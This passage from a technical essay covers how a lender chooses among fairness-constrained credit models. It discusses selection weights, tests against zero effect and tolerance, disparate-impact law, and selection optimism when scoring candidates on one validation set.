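The selection weight w is the most extra loss, in nats, that the lender will accept to reduce ACE by one unit. At w = 0.5, for example, the lender will accept up to 0.005 nats of extra loss to reduce ACE by one percentage point. B has 0.004 nats more loss than A but 0.040 less ACE, so it beats A when w is above 0.004/0.040 = 0.10. The other switching points are calculated the same way.

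| Selection weight w | Pick |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | A |
| 0.10 to 0.52 | B |
| 0.52 to 3.0 | E |
| Above 3.0 | F |

No weight selects C, although it is on the frontier and two of the other rules choose it. Its ACE of 0.050 is halfway between those of B and E, but its loss of 0.502 is above the midpoint of their losses, 0.4995, so either B or E has a lower total at any weight.

Averaging the predictions of B and E for each applicant gives a model that dominates C. The ACE of this blend is the average of the two ACEs, so its absolute value is at most 0.050. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the blend's loss cannot exceed the average of the two losses, which is 0.4995. A lender with a limit of 0.05 should therefore add the blend to the candidates.

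Cotter and colleagues prove that with one constraint, a random mixture of at most two models from a training run can match the best random mixture of all of them. Perrone and colleagues object to random mixtures because the same applicant could get a loan one day and a refusal the next. Averaging the two models' probabilities avoids this, but the lender then has to maintain both models.

The gap at C can also mislead a lender that moves along the frontier one step at a time and stops when the next step adds too much loss for the reduction in ACE. At a weight of 0.55, the lender would stop at B, because moving to C adds 0.018/0.030 = 0.60 nats per unit of ACE. But moving directly from B to E adds only 0.031/0.060 ≈ 0.52 nats per unit, which is below the weight. The lender should compare the totals of all the candidates, not just those of neighbors.

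Plečko and Bareinboim use a similar ratio to choose which causal paths to remove. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, they divide the reduction in the gap between the groups' average predictions by the increase in loss, averaging over the orders in which a team could remove the paths. In the census salary example, removing the direct effect of gender had the best ratio. The ratio helps a team that can accept only a limited increase in loss, but it doesn't show whether the remaining paths are acceptable.

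### Choosing by eye

Some teams choose a model by inspecting a plot of the scores. In the insurance study, Boonen and colleagues did this for another model, a neural network with a counterfactual penalty, to set the penalty strength λ. They split the data into five folds, as in cross-fitting, and plotted the average validation loss (squared error, not cross-entropy) and the average difference between real and counterfactual predictions against λ. They chose the value at which both were "jointly low", which was 1 on one dataset and 5 on the other.

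Choosing a model by eye from a plot of the two curves is quick, and it lets the team notice an erratic curve that a formula would miss. But the two curves usually move in opposite directions, and where both look low depends on how the axes are drawn. If the lender fits each axis to the range of its scores, the curves cross between C and E. If the loss axis starts at zero, the loss curve looks almost flat and F seems to add little loss. Another team with the same numbers could reasonably choose a different model.

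### Searching for the smallest penalty that passes a test

Plečko and Bareinboim mention choosing λ from a grid by inspection, but they propose an automatic procedure instead. Their training penalty is λ times the sum of squared differences between each causal effect on the predictions and its target. In line with their business-necessity argument, the target is zero only for the paths the team wants to remove, and the effect on the real outcome for the others. The algorithm looks for the smallest λ at which the model meets its targets on new data:

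1. Start with a range for λ from zero to some large value.
2. Train a neural network with λ at the midpoint of the range.
3. On separate evaluation data, estimate the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious effect in each group, and test whether each one equals its target.
4. If any of the four tests rejects its target, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
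5. Repeat from step 2 until the range is narrower than a chosen precision, then return the last model.

Each step halves the range, so narrowing it from 1,000 to a precision of 1 takes only 10 models. The team doesn't need a selection weight or a limit on the ACE.

An implementation should return the passing model with the smallest λ, because the last step as written returns the last model trained, which may have failed. Suppose the range is 0 to 8, the precision is 1, and models pass when λ is at least 3.3. The search tries 4, which passes, then 2 and 3, which both fail. It returns the model with λ = 3, but it should return the one with λ = 4.

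The search also can't recover from an early mistake. If a fair model fails at the first midpoint by chance, every later λ will be in the upper half of the range. With four independent tests at the 5 percent level, a model that meets all its targets exactly would fail at least one test 19 percent of the time.

### Why passing the test is weak evidence

The more serious weakness is that the test may fail to reject an effect of zero only because the sample is too small to detect the effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the ACE is about 0.011, so C's effect of 0.050 is more than four standard errors from zero and C fails. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.035, so the same effect is only 1.4 standard errors from zero and C passes. A model with a true ACE of 0.050 would pass about 71 percent of the time with 100 people in each group and less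 than 1 percent of the time with 1,000.

The lender could therefore make its models look fairer by collecting less data. With 25 people in each group, any estimate below 0.139 passes, and the algorithm would select the unconstrained model.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. A penalized model rarely has an effect of exactly zero, so with enough data the test will reject almost any model, however small its effect. With 10,000 people in each group, even E fails, and the lender would have to deploy F and accept another 0.045 nats of loss to remove an effect of 2 percentage points. More data makes the method work better, as Plečko and Bareinboim expect, if the goal is to get as close to zero as possible, but not if the team would be satisfied with a small effect.

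Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, avoid the problem with large samples by testing against a tolerance. They keep every model unless the data show that its unfairness exceeds the tolerance, and then choose the one with the lowest validation error. For the lender, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a 95 percent one-sided confidence bound, the rule is

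Minimize L subject to U − 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0.05

The next table compares this rule with the test for zero effect, assuming that the estimates stay the same at every sample size and that the test covers only the ACE.

| People in each group | Standard error | Smallest penalty that passes a test of zero effect | Lowest loss with lower bound at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.071 | A | A |
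| 50 | 0.050 | B | A |
| 100 | 0.035 | C | B |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | E | C |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | F | C |

With plenty of data, the rule from Xue and colleagues picks C, as does the plain limit of 0.05. With little data, it is even more lenient than the test for zero effect. At 100 people per group, it picks B because the lower bound on B's ACE is only 0.022, even though the estimate of 0.080 is well above the tolerance.

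Xue and colleagues applied their rule to the COMPAS data, with a stricter measure than the ACE. They measured how much a model's error rate could rise if each person's race and gender changed and everything else stayed the same. They set the tolerance at 3.65 percent, the midpoint of several estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent, so that the model would add no more error than the justice system already makes. Few teams have such a benchmark, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general method for choosing the tolerance.

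The candidates were logistic regressions with no fairness penalty and different strengths of an ordinary penalty on large coefficients. The rule picked a model that ignored gender. Over 50 repetitions, the selected models had an average unfairness of 0.02 on separate audit data, compared with 0.06 for an unpenalized regression, while accuracy fell from 67 to 66 percent. Three methods that reduce gaps between groups had an average unfairness of 0.07 to 0.18, higher than the unpenalized regression. One of them gave race a large weight to even out the groups' results.

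The COMPAS result is encouraging because the selected models' effects were well below the tolerance, so their success did not depend on a wide confidence interval. The rule doesn't guarantee this because, like the test for zero effect, it accepts a model when the evidence is inconclusive. A test that required evidence of fairness would reject any model whose effect might still exceed the tolerance.

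## Why the trade-off weight is ambiguous

Loss is in nats and the ACE is a difference between probabilities, so the two scores have no common unit. A rule that picks one model must still set, explicitly or implicitly, how much loss counts as equal to a given change in the ACE.

If the lender doesn't state a trade-off rate, its choices can imply inconsistent ones. With a limit of 0.05 on the ACE, the lender deploys C. Compared with B, it accepts 0.018 nats of extra loss to reduce the ACE by 0.030, or 0.60 nats per unit. Yet it doesn't move from C to E, which would add only 0.43 nats per unit of further reduction. This makes sense if something happens at 0.05, such as a regulator opening an inquiry. If the lender chose 0.05 because it is a round number, it is inconsistent to accept 0.60 nats per unit and refuse 0.43.

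A weighted sum at least makes the trade-off rate explicit through the selection weight w. But the same w can select different models depending on seemingly minor choices.

### Nats, bits and odds

Suppose the lender chooses w = 0.6. One analyst computes the loss with natural logarithms. Another uses base 2, which gives the loss in bits and divides every loss figure by 0.693. The table shows L + 0.6U for both.

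| Candidate | Total with loss in nats | Total with loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.552 | 0.764 |
| B | 0.532 | 0.746 |
| C | 0.532 | 0.754 |
| D | 0.547 | 0.771 |
| E | **0.527** | 0.755 |
| F | 0.563 | 0.811 |

The first analyst deploys E. The second deploys B, which has the lowest total, 0.746, when loss is measured in bits. To agree with the first, the second would have to use w = 0.6/0.693 = 0.87. Software that sums the loss over all 2,000 applicants instead of averaging it would pick A, because B's loss would then exceed A's by 8 nats. These mistakes are easy to fix once noticed, but a weight copied from another project is useless without its units.

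The scale of the ACE is harder to settle because more than one scale is defensible. Suppose half the applicants have secure jobs, and consider two new models. In model P, belonging to group 1 raises the predicted repayment probability from 0.95 to 0.99 for applicants with secure jobs and has no effect for the others. In model Q, it raises the probability from 0.57 to 0.63 for applicants without secure jobs and has no effect for the others.

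| Model | ACE on probabilities | Average effect on log odds |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.020 | 0.83 |
| Q | 0.030 | 0.13 |

P is fairer on the probability scale and Q is fairer on the odds scale, so no conversion of w will make the two scales agree. The odds scale gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. In P, the predicted risk of default for people with secure jobs is five times as high in group 0 as in group 1, but the difference is 4 percentage points. A lender that sets interest rates in proportion to expected losses has a reason to prefer the probability scale. Nabi and Shpitser, who limited odds ratios in their experiments, would have ranked Q as fairer.

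### Candidates that affect the choice without winning

The distance rule implicitly sets a trade-off by rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1, which treats the full range of loss as equal in importance to the full range of ACE. The lender's candidates span 0.080 nats of loss and 0.115 units of ACE, so the rule starts from a rate of about 0.70 nats per unit of ACE. That rate depends only on the highest and lowest values of each score among the candidates.

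Now suppose the lender deletes F, which it never meant to deploy. The range of loss shrinks to 0.035 and the range of ACE to 0.100, so the rate halves to 0.35.

| Candidate | Distance with F in the set | Distance after deleting F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| E | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The choice moves from E to B, though neither model has changed. Anyone who prefers B could get it chosen by leaving out the strictest penalty, and nothing in the final report would look wrong. The lender can prevent this by fixing the ideal point and both ranges before it trains any models. A weighted sum avoids the problem because deleting a losing candidate doesn't change the other totals.

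A different limitation of the weighted sum is that no w selects C, as shown in the previous section. For a given w, candidates with equal totals lie on a straight line in a plot of loss against ACE, and C is 0.0025 nats above the line joining B and E.

That is a fact about straight lines, not about C. If the lender believes that large disparities are more than proportionally worse than small ones, it can minimize L + wU² instead. C then wins for any w between about 4.6 and 6.2. At w = 5, for example, the totals are 0.516 for B, 0.5145 for C and 0.517 for E. Whether C is a sensible compromise or a model that no one should choose thus depends on whether the lender squares the ACE, and neither version is more correct. (A gap of 0.0025 nats is also small enough for another validation sample to remove it.)

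### Why λ does not supply w

The training penalty λ does not determine which weight to use when selecting among the candidates. If training perfectly minimizes loss plus λ times the ACE, then λ is the trade-off rate between the two for that particular model, because at the minimum a small further reduction in ACE raises the loss by λ nats per unit of ACE. But each candidate is then the best one at its own λ, so using λ as the selection weight still leaves open which λ to use.

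In practice the numbers match even less closely. With a squared penalty, the rate is 2λ times the ACE, so λ = 10 gives 0.4 nats per unit of ACE for a model with an ACE of 0.02 and 1.0 for a model with an ACE of 0.05. The penalty is also computed on the training data and may measure something other than the ACE.

### Splitting the loss by causal path

Plečko and Bareinboim make the rate of exchange more informative by calculating it separately for each causal path. Their causal fairness/utility ratio, from the previous section, is the reduction in the gap between groups divided by the path-specific excess loss. The excess loss is the loss of the best model without the path minus the loss of the best model with it.

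The excess loss depends on which other paths the team has already removed. Their linear example has a direct effect α and an indirect effect βγ, where γ is the mediator's effect on the outcome. Half the people belong to each group, the mediator has random variation with variance σ², and the loss is squared error. If the team removes the direct path first,

Excess loss of the direct path = α²/2

Excess loss of the indirect path = β²γ²/2 + γ²σ² + αβγ

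Removing the indirect path first moves the shared term αβγ to the direct path. (The paper's printed formulas halve this term and give a direct ratio of size 1/α, but the correct size is 2/α.) The next table sets α, β, γ and σ² to 1, so removing either path reduces the gap by 1.

| Order of removal | Excess loss, direct | Excess loss, indirect | Ratio, direct | Ratio, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
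| Direct path first | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Indirect path first | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average of both orders | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first row alone, the direct path's trade-off looks five times as good as the indirect path's, while the second row shows no difference. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average over all orders, which splits the shared term equally. This average gives each path its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint total among contributors. It requires a model for every combination of paths, so the direct, indirect and spurious paths need 8 models, and ten separate paths would need 1,024.

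The example also exaggerates the losses, because its models have no intercept. With both paths removed, the model predicts zero for everyone instead of the average outcome. Adding an intercept reduces the total excess loss from 3 to 2. Closing every path still adds more loss than bringing only the ACE to zero, which the team could do at an excess loss of 1 by letting a direct effect cancel the indirect one.

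In the census salary example, the direct effect of gender had the best ratio. Removing the indirect effect also narrowed the gap substantially, but it led to the largest excess loss because education and work help a lot in predicting pay. The imagined government team therefore removed only the direct effect.

The ratio can also favor a change that the ACE does not count. On the COMPAS data, loss measured how far the model fell short of perfectly ranking reoffenders above others. Removing the indirect effect of race raised the loss by about 12 points and narrowed the gap by 5, while removing the spurious effect raised it by 6 and narrowed the gap by 3. Removing the spurious effect had the better ratio, at 0.50 against 0.42. But that effect comes from confounders and is not part of the ACE, so removing it would not improve a model's ACE score.

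In the other example, a bank predicting credit-card defaults found that removing the indirect effect of gender worsened predictive performance by 5 points and narrowed the gap by 1.5. The bank kept the effect because a regulatory consultant had advised that the mediators reflected customers' spending behavior and that using them was justifiable. The ratio played no part in the decision.

A team can therefore use the ratio to rank paths, but not to decide which of them are unfair or when to stop removing them. At w = 0.6 the lender should accept any ratio above 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 units per nat, but that threshold depends on the same choice of w. The ratio also changes with the choice of loss, and it is unreliable for paths whose removal adds little or no loss. Plečko and Bareinboim set it to zero when the excess loss is zero, so a path that can be removed without increasing the loss gets the same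 score as one whose removal achieves nothing.

### Putting a price on errors and disparities

The most direct way to justify a weight is to put both scores into money or harm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* describes a firm's interest in accuracy as

Utility = true positive rate − k × false positive rate

where, for a lender, the first rate is the share of good borrowers it approves and the second is the share of defaulters it approves. The constant k can come from the accounts. If a repaid loan earns $1,000, a default costs $3,000 and 67.5 percent of applicants would repay, k is (0.325 × 3,000)/(0.675 × 1,000) = 1.44.

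This weighs one kind of error against another, but it doesn't put a value on disparity. The lender can get closer to one by working out what each choice implies about that value. Suppose that, at the planned cut-off, E earns $3 less per applicant than B and its ACE on approvals is 6 percentage points lower. A lender that deploys B has decided that reducing the ACE by one percentage point is worth less than 50 cents per applicant. The figure doesn't show whether the lender is right, but its managers, its customers and a regulator can all understand it, unlike 0.52 nats per unit. This approach is weakest at valuing harm, because much of the harm of discrimination has no market price.

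### Limits and the Upstart dispute

A limit fixed in advance avoids the need to choose a trade-off weight. It also protects against choosing a rule to suit a favorite model, but someone still has to justify the limit. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes a dispute over this issue. Upstart, a company that underwrites loans with machine learning, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs and tuned the settings to look for models with a smaller disparity.

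The monitor used the uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure to decide which of these alternative models performed well enough. It reasoned that an alternative served the company's purposes about as well as the existing model if its performance fell within the existing model's uncertainty range. Several met this standard. Upstart declined to adopt the recommended approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides could not agree on how to judge comparable performance, and the monitorship ended in an impasse.

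The monitor's tolerance is not arbitrary, but it depends on how much data the company has if the range reflects sampling error. For the hypothetical lender, the same reasoning would mean choosing the candidate with the lowest ACE among those whose loss lies within the 95 percent interval around A's. The table assumes the estimates stay the same and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

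| Validation applicants | Tolerated extra loss (nats) | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.044 | E |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | C |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | B |
| 200,000 | 0.002 | A |

A large bank would thus never have to give up accuracy, while a small one would have to give up a lot. The loss a business can bear has little to do with the size of its validation set, so a tolerance set in money or extra defaults is easier to defend.

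### Asking the people affected

A lender can also ask a panel of customers, staff and consumer advocates to choose between pairs of models, given the expected approvals and defaults in each group. This is better than asking them for a weight. Preferring E to B implies a w above 0.52, and preferring A to B implies a w below 0.10. No w fits a person who prefers C to both B and E, which suggests that a weighted sum is the wrong way to represent that person's values.

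Panel members disagree about the weight, and averaging their answers may not settle it. If half the members choose a weight of 0.05 and half choose 4, the first group prefers model A and the second prefers model F. The average weight is about 2, which selects model E. That may be a fair compromise, but the selected model depends on the makeup of the panel.

### The legal test

United States law has a test that resembles the lender's problem. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that treats everyone by the same rule can still be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, cases in employment, housing and credit have followed three broadly similar steps:

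1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact, usually a gap in selection rates.
2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

The third step would require a rate of exchange, but the law has never set one. Some courts have required an employment alternative to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has suggested "comparably effective". The housing department rejected the stricter wording, and guidance on credit has used several versions. Part of the confusion dates from 1991, when Congress defined alternative employment practices by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, which was itself unclear. That was the day before a Supreme Court decision that Congress wanted to undo.

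Under the strict reading, the lender can keep A, since every other candidate has a higher loss. Under the looser reading, B is probably comparable, but it is unclear whether E is. Past enforcement suggests that an alternative can be acceptable even if it costs the lender some money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) identified alternatives that would have reduced lenders' revenue in its cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which concerned policies that let car dealers add to customers' interest rates.

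*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* proposes a stricter definition. The alternative must have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates and be at least as accurate, and both results must be reasonable projections for future applicants. Measured scores aren't enough, because a plaintiff could always construct a useless rule that approves exactly the good borrowers in the firm's development data and everyone in the later data, giving it perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second. The definition avoids the need for a trade-off weight only by never letting the firm's accuracy fall.

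The same paper weakens the common defense that a trade-off is inevitable when groups repay at different rates. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 770 in group 1 and 580 in group 0 would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people and have a utility of 1. To equalize approval rates with the smallest loss of utility, it would reject 190 of the 1,350 good borrowers, all from group 1, and its utility would fall to 0.86. So whenever a real model's utility is below 0.86, some rule with equal approval rates does at least as well. For example, a model that approves 85 percent of good borrowers and 40 percent of defaulters has a utility of only 0.27. The theorem rules out the claim that no alternative exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one, so a lender could still argue that a reasonable search failed.

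### The federal retreat and the European position

Federal agencies have stopped supporting the disparate impact doctrine in lending. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21. GRIP's *CFPB rejects disparate impact theory* notes that it was published almost exactly a year after President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate the doctrine where possible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the statute.

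On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court to challenge the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

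Other agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Departments of Transportation and Education have rescinded their disparate-impact rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the doctrine in employment law, because Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991.

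A lender in the United States therefore faces less federal enforcement but unsettled law, and a model it deploys now may still be in use when the courts rule. It must also consider the opposite risk, that a fairness intervention is itself unlawful. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that comparing finished models by their effects on groups is permissible because no individual decision turns on race, but concedes that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. By that reasoning, the lender's candidate models trained with a fairness penalty are more open to legal challenge than models found by varying seeds or inputs.

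European Union law applies a similar test, proportionality. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as a justification. The court decides how much is sufficient in each case, so this law also lets the lender argue that a trade-off is justified but does not set a value of w.

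### Publishing the frontier

Since no weight is uniquely right, the lender could publish the whole frontier with both scores in stated units. Readers could then apply their own weights and see that B has a third less ACE than A but 0.004 nats more validation loss, which a single total would hide. Publication also makes it harder to delete an inconvenient candidate or pick a flattering scale afterwards.

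Firms have a reason to resist publishing the frontier. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* points out that a rejected model with less disparity could serve as evidence that the firm knew of a viable alternative. The paper would require the firm to justify the rejection. This is fair to applicants, but it gives firms a reason not to look for such models unless the law also requires a search. A published frontier can also be selective, since the firm decides which models to train and how to measure performance.

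The more basic objection is that someone must still choose the one model that decides applications. If the lender publishes the frontier without giving a reason for its choice, it leaves its weight unstated and in practice will set it to suit its own interests. The lender can instead state the range of weights that supports its choice, which for B is 0.10 to 0.52 nats per unit of ACE, and name the person who accepted it, so that critics can dispute the range.

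## How choosing on the validation set overfits it

Even if every candidate's validation scores are unbiased before the lender uses them to choose, part of the best-scoring candidate's lead usually comes from favorable errors. That candidate will therefore tend to do worse on new applicants than on the validation set. Selection optimism is the size of that shortfall.

### Choosing the luckiest error

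Every score is the sum of two parts:

Estimated ACE = true ACE + error

The error in a candidate's estimated ACE depends on which people are in the validation set, and it averages zero over repeated samples. Suppose two candidates both have a true ACE of 0.05, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.06. The lower estimate is 0.06 only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is 0.045. The lender gains nothing by choosing the model with the lower estimate, because both have the same true ACE, but the ACE it reports will be too small on average.

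For n candidates with the same true ACE and independent, normally distributed errors,

Average lowest estimate = true ACE − cₙ × standard error

where cₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a true ACE of 0.05 and the standard error of 0.011 for 1,000 people in each group.

| Candidates | cₙ | Average lowest estimate, independent errors | Average lowest estimate, errors with a correlation of 0.98 |
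|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

With 20 candidates and independent errors, the selected model's estimated ACE is 0.021 lower than its true ACE. At a selection weight of 0.5, the lender would accept about 0.010 nats of extra loss in exchange for this nonexistent reduction.

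If the candidates really differ, part of the apparent gain is real. Suppose the true ACEs of 20 candidates vary around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.011, the same as the standard error. The lowest estimate then averages 0.021, and the true ACE of the candidate that has it averages 0.035. Half of the apparent improvement survives on new data. In general, the share that survives is

Real share = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

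where the spread is the standard deviation of the true ACEs. This is why retraining with new seeds is more vulnerable than a grid of penalties. Seeds may produce models that hardly differ in their true ACE, whereas the lender's candidates range from 0.120 to 0.005, and luck rarely reverses differences that large.

A limit on the ACE doesn't prevent this overfitting. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and every candidate has a true ACE of 0.06. Each candidate would pass by luck 18 percent of the time. With 20 candidates and independent errors, at least one would pass 98 percent of the time, and the lender would deploy a model that exceeds the limit.

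### Errors that candidates share

These figures are too pessimistic for most real comparisons, because the lender scores all its candidates on the same applicants. If the validation set happens to include unusually well-paid members of group 1, the estimate will be too high for every candidate that uses income.

To see the effect, split each error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every estimate equally, so it can't influence the choice. If the correlation between errors is ρ, only the own part contributes to the optimism:

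Average lowest estimate = true ACE − cₙ × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

The difference between the ACEs of candidates C and D had a standard error of 0.0022, which implies a correlation of 0.98 between the two estimates. The last column of the table uses this correlation. With 20 candidates, the optimism falls from 0.021 to 0.003, and the chance that some candidate wrongly passes the limit falls from 98 percent to about 26 percent.

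The shared error still makes the winner's estimate as uncertain as any other candidate's, and an unusual validation set can push all the candidates' estimates below the limit at once.

There is an exception when candidates are compared by absolute ACE, where correlated errors can make the optimism worse. Suppose two candidates have true ACEs of +0.02 and −0.02, and their estimates have exactly the same error. Any error then moves one estimate closer to zero and the other further away. The smaller absolute estimate averages about 0.012, compared with 0.014 if the errors were independent. This can happen when the candidates include some overcorrected models.

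### Why the ACE is more exposed than the loss

Both of the lender's scores have a standard error of about 0.011 in their own units. An error of 0.021, about twice that, is 4 percent of a loss of 0.5 but more than 40 percent of an ACE of 0.05. How much such errors affect the final choice depends on the selection rule. Errors in the ACE have little influence when the selection weight is small, and full influence when the rule simply picks the model with the lowest ACE.

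The difference is larger when one group is small. If only 100 of the 2,000 applicants belong to group 1, the standard error of the loss stays the same, but the standard error of the ACE rises to 0.026. If 20 candidates each had a true ACE of 0.05 and their errors were independent, the lowest estimate would then average close to zero.

Extreme weights have a similar effect even when the groups are equal in size. Suppose one member of group 1 has a propensity score of 0.02 and therefore a weight of 50. In the weighted estimator, lowering this person's prediction from 0.80 to 0.40 lowers the ACE by 50 × 0.40/2,000 = 0.010. If the person repays, the same change raises the average loss by only 0.0003 nats. Choosing the model with the lowest ACE can therefore favor models that happen to give low predictions to a few unusual people. The doubly robust estimator reduces this risk because it applies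 the weights only to the errors of its regressions.

### Leakage through the nuisance models

The nuisance models can also contribute to this overfitting if the lender fits them on the validation set. An overfitted propensity model no longer adjusts for confounding, so the weighted estimator returns the raw gap between the groups. This bias differs between candidates, so the lender can end up choosing a model whose estimated effect is small only because of the bias.

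In the earlier age example, 80 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0 were aged 40 or over. Suppose a candidate has a true ACE of 0.05 but gives older applicants predictions that are 0.075 lower than those of younger applicants. The raw gap is

0.05 − (0.80 − 0.40) × 0.075 = 0.02

The candidate looks much fairer than it is because a difference between age groups offsets the effect of group membership. More candidates give the lender more chances to find such an offset. A larger validation set won't help if the propensity model is flexible enough to overfit the larger set too.

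Overfitted regressions also make the doubly robust estimator's standard error too small. Suppose the regressions reproduce each applicant's own prediction exactly and use the most similar person in the other group for the comparison. The correction terms are then zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.008, although the true one is at least 0.011. As a result, differences due to chance look more reliable than they are.

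Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, describe a related failure in models that convert raw data into a form other models can use. They measure unfairness by the gap in selection rates. Earlier methods estimated an upper bound on that gap, but Luo and colleagues warn that overfitting to the training and validation sets can make the bound too low. Their method trains an auxiliary model to guess each person's group on one part of the data and tests fairness on another part. On three datasets, each of six earlier methods either broke the fairness limit at least 10 percent of the time or predicted less well than theirs. The experiments don't show how much of this came from leakage, but the auxiliary model is similar enough to a propensity model that the same precaution makes sense.

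### Tuning after seeing the scores

So far the lender has scored a fixed set of candidates once. In practice, a team looks at the scores, changes a setting, retrains and looks again. Each change the team keeps may have scored better partly by chance, and the next change starts from that model.

Suppose a team tries ten small changes to the model, one after another, none of which affects the true ACE, and keeps each change that lowers the estimated ACE. If the difference between versions has a standard error of 0.0022, each change lowers the estimate by 0.4 × 0.0022 = 0.0009 on average, because the team keeps only the favorable differences. If the errors of different changes are independent and add up, the ACE appears to fall by 0.009 after ten changes. Choosing once among 11 separate models with the same degree of correlation would understate the ACE by only about 0.0025. The team scores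 11 models in both cases, but deciding on each change separately in effect searches all 1,024 combinations of the ten changes.

Choosing how to measure the ACE based on the results also overfits the validation set. If the team tries several limits for the propensity scores or several ways to group ages and reports the version with the lowest ACE, the result is optimistic even though the model never changed.

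Existing statistical tools don't cover this kind of overfitting well. The stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* assumes that the developer fixes the training procedure in advance and draws models from it independently. The paper leaves for future work searches guided by earlier results. Panero and colleagues divide the uncertainty about a model's fairness into four parts, from random variation in outcomes, parameter estimation, model selection and data sampling. Their methods estimate the parts due to parameter estimation and sampling, but not the part due to selection.

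### Luck in training

Retrained models differ partly because of measurement error, but one random seed may also produce a truly fairer model than another. The lender keeps that advantage when it deploys the model. It needs to know how much of the variation between models is real and how much disappears on new people.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks 50 times on the same census data to predict income. They measured fairness by average odds, the average of the gaps between men and women in true positive and false positive rates. This average varied widely between runs, while overall predictive performance hardly changed. Three methods for reducing bias did not remove the variation.

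To find the cause, they varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. The fairness scores of different runs rose and fell together during training when the runs shared the same data order (average correlation 0.94), but not when they shared only the same initial weights (0.04). So data order was the main source of the variation, and the most recent batches had the largest effect.

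Groups with few examples were the least stable. Women with high incomes were the smallest group, and the share of them whose predicted class changed during late training was almost twice that of any other group. The ACE of a predicted probability should vary less than these measures, since it doesn't jump when a prediction crosses a cut-off, but Ganesh and colleagues did not test it.

The most important result for the lender from Ganesh and colleagues is that fairness varied as much between passes through the data in one training run as it did between separate runs. A team that saves the model after every pass and keeps the one with the lowest ACE has therefore searched over many models, even if it reports training only one. They recommend looking at many passes to estimate how much fairness varies, because this takes little compute. This is sensible for measuring the variation, but the best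 score found this way is subject to selection optimism. Their own best score is too, because they scored every model on the same test set.

### Ten thousand retrained models

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* tests selection optimism in fairness most directly, using the gap in selection rates between men and women. The researchers drew up to 100 models at random from the 10,000 retrained models of each type and chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, which serves as the lender's validation set. On a separate test set, they compared the chosen model's gap and utility (the measure of the firm's interest in accuracy introduced earlier) with the average of the models drawn. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. The Adult data had 32,561 people and the German Credit data had 1,000.

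| Dataset | Model and source of variation | Change in gap | Change in utility | Pick had the smallest gap on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree, resampling | −0.045 | −0.011 | 73 percent |
| Adult | Logistic regression, resampling | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64 percent |
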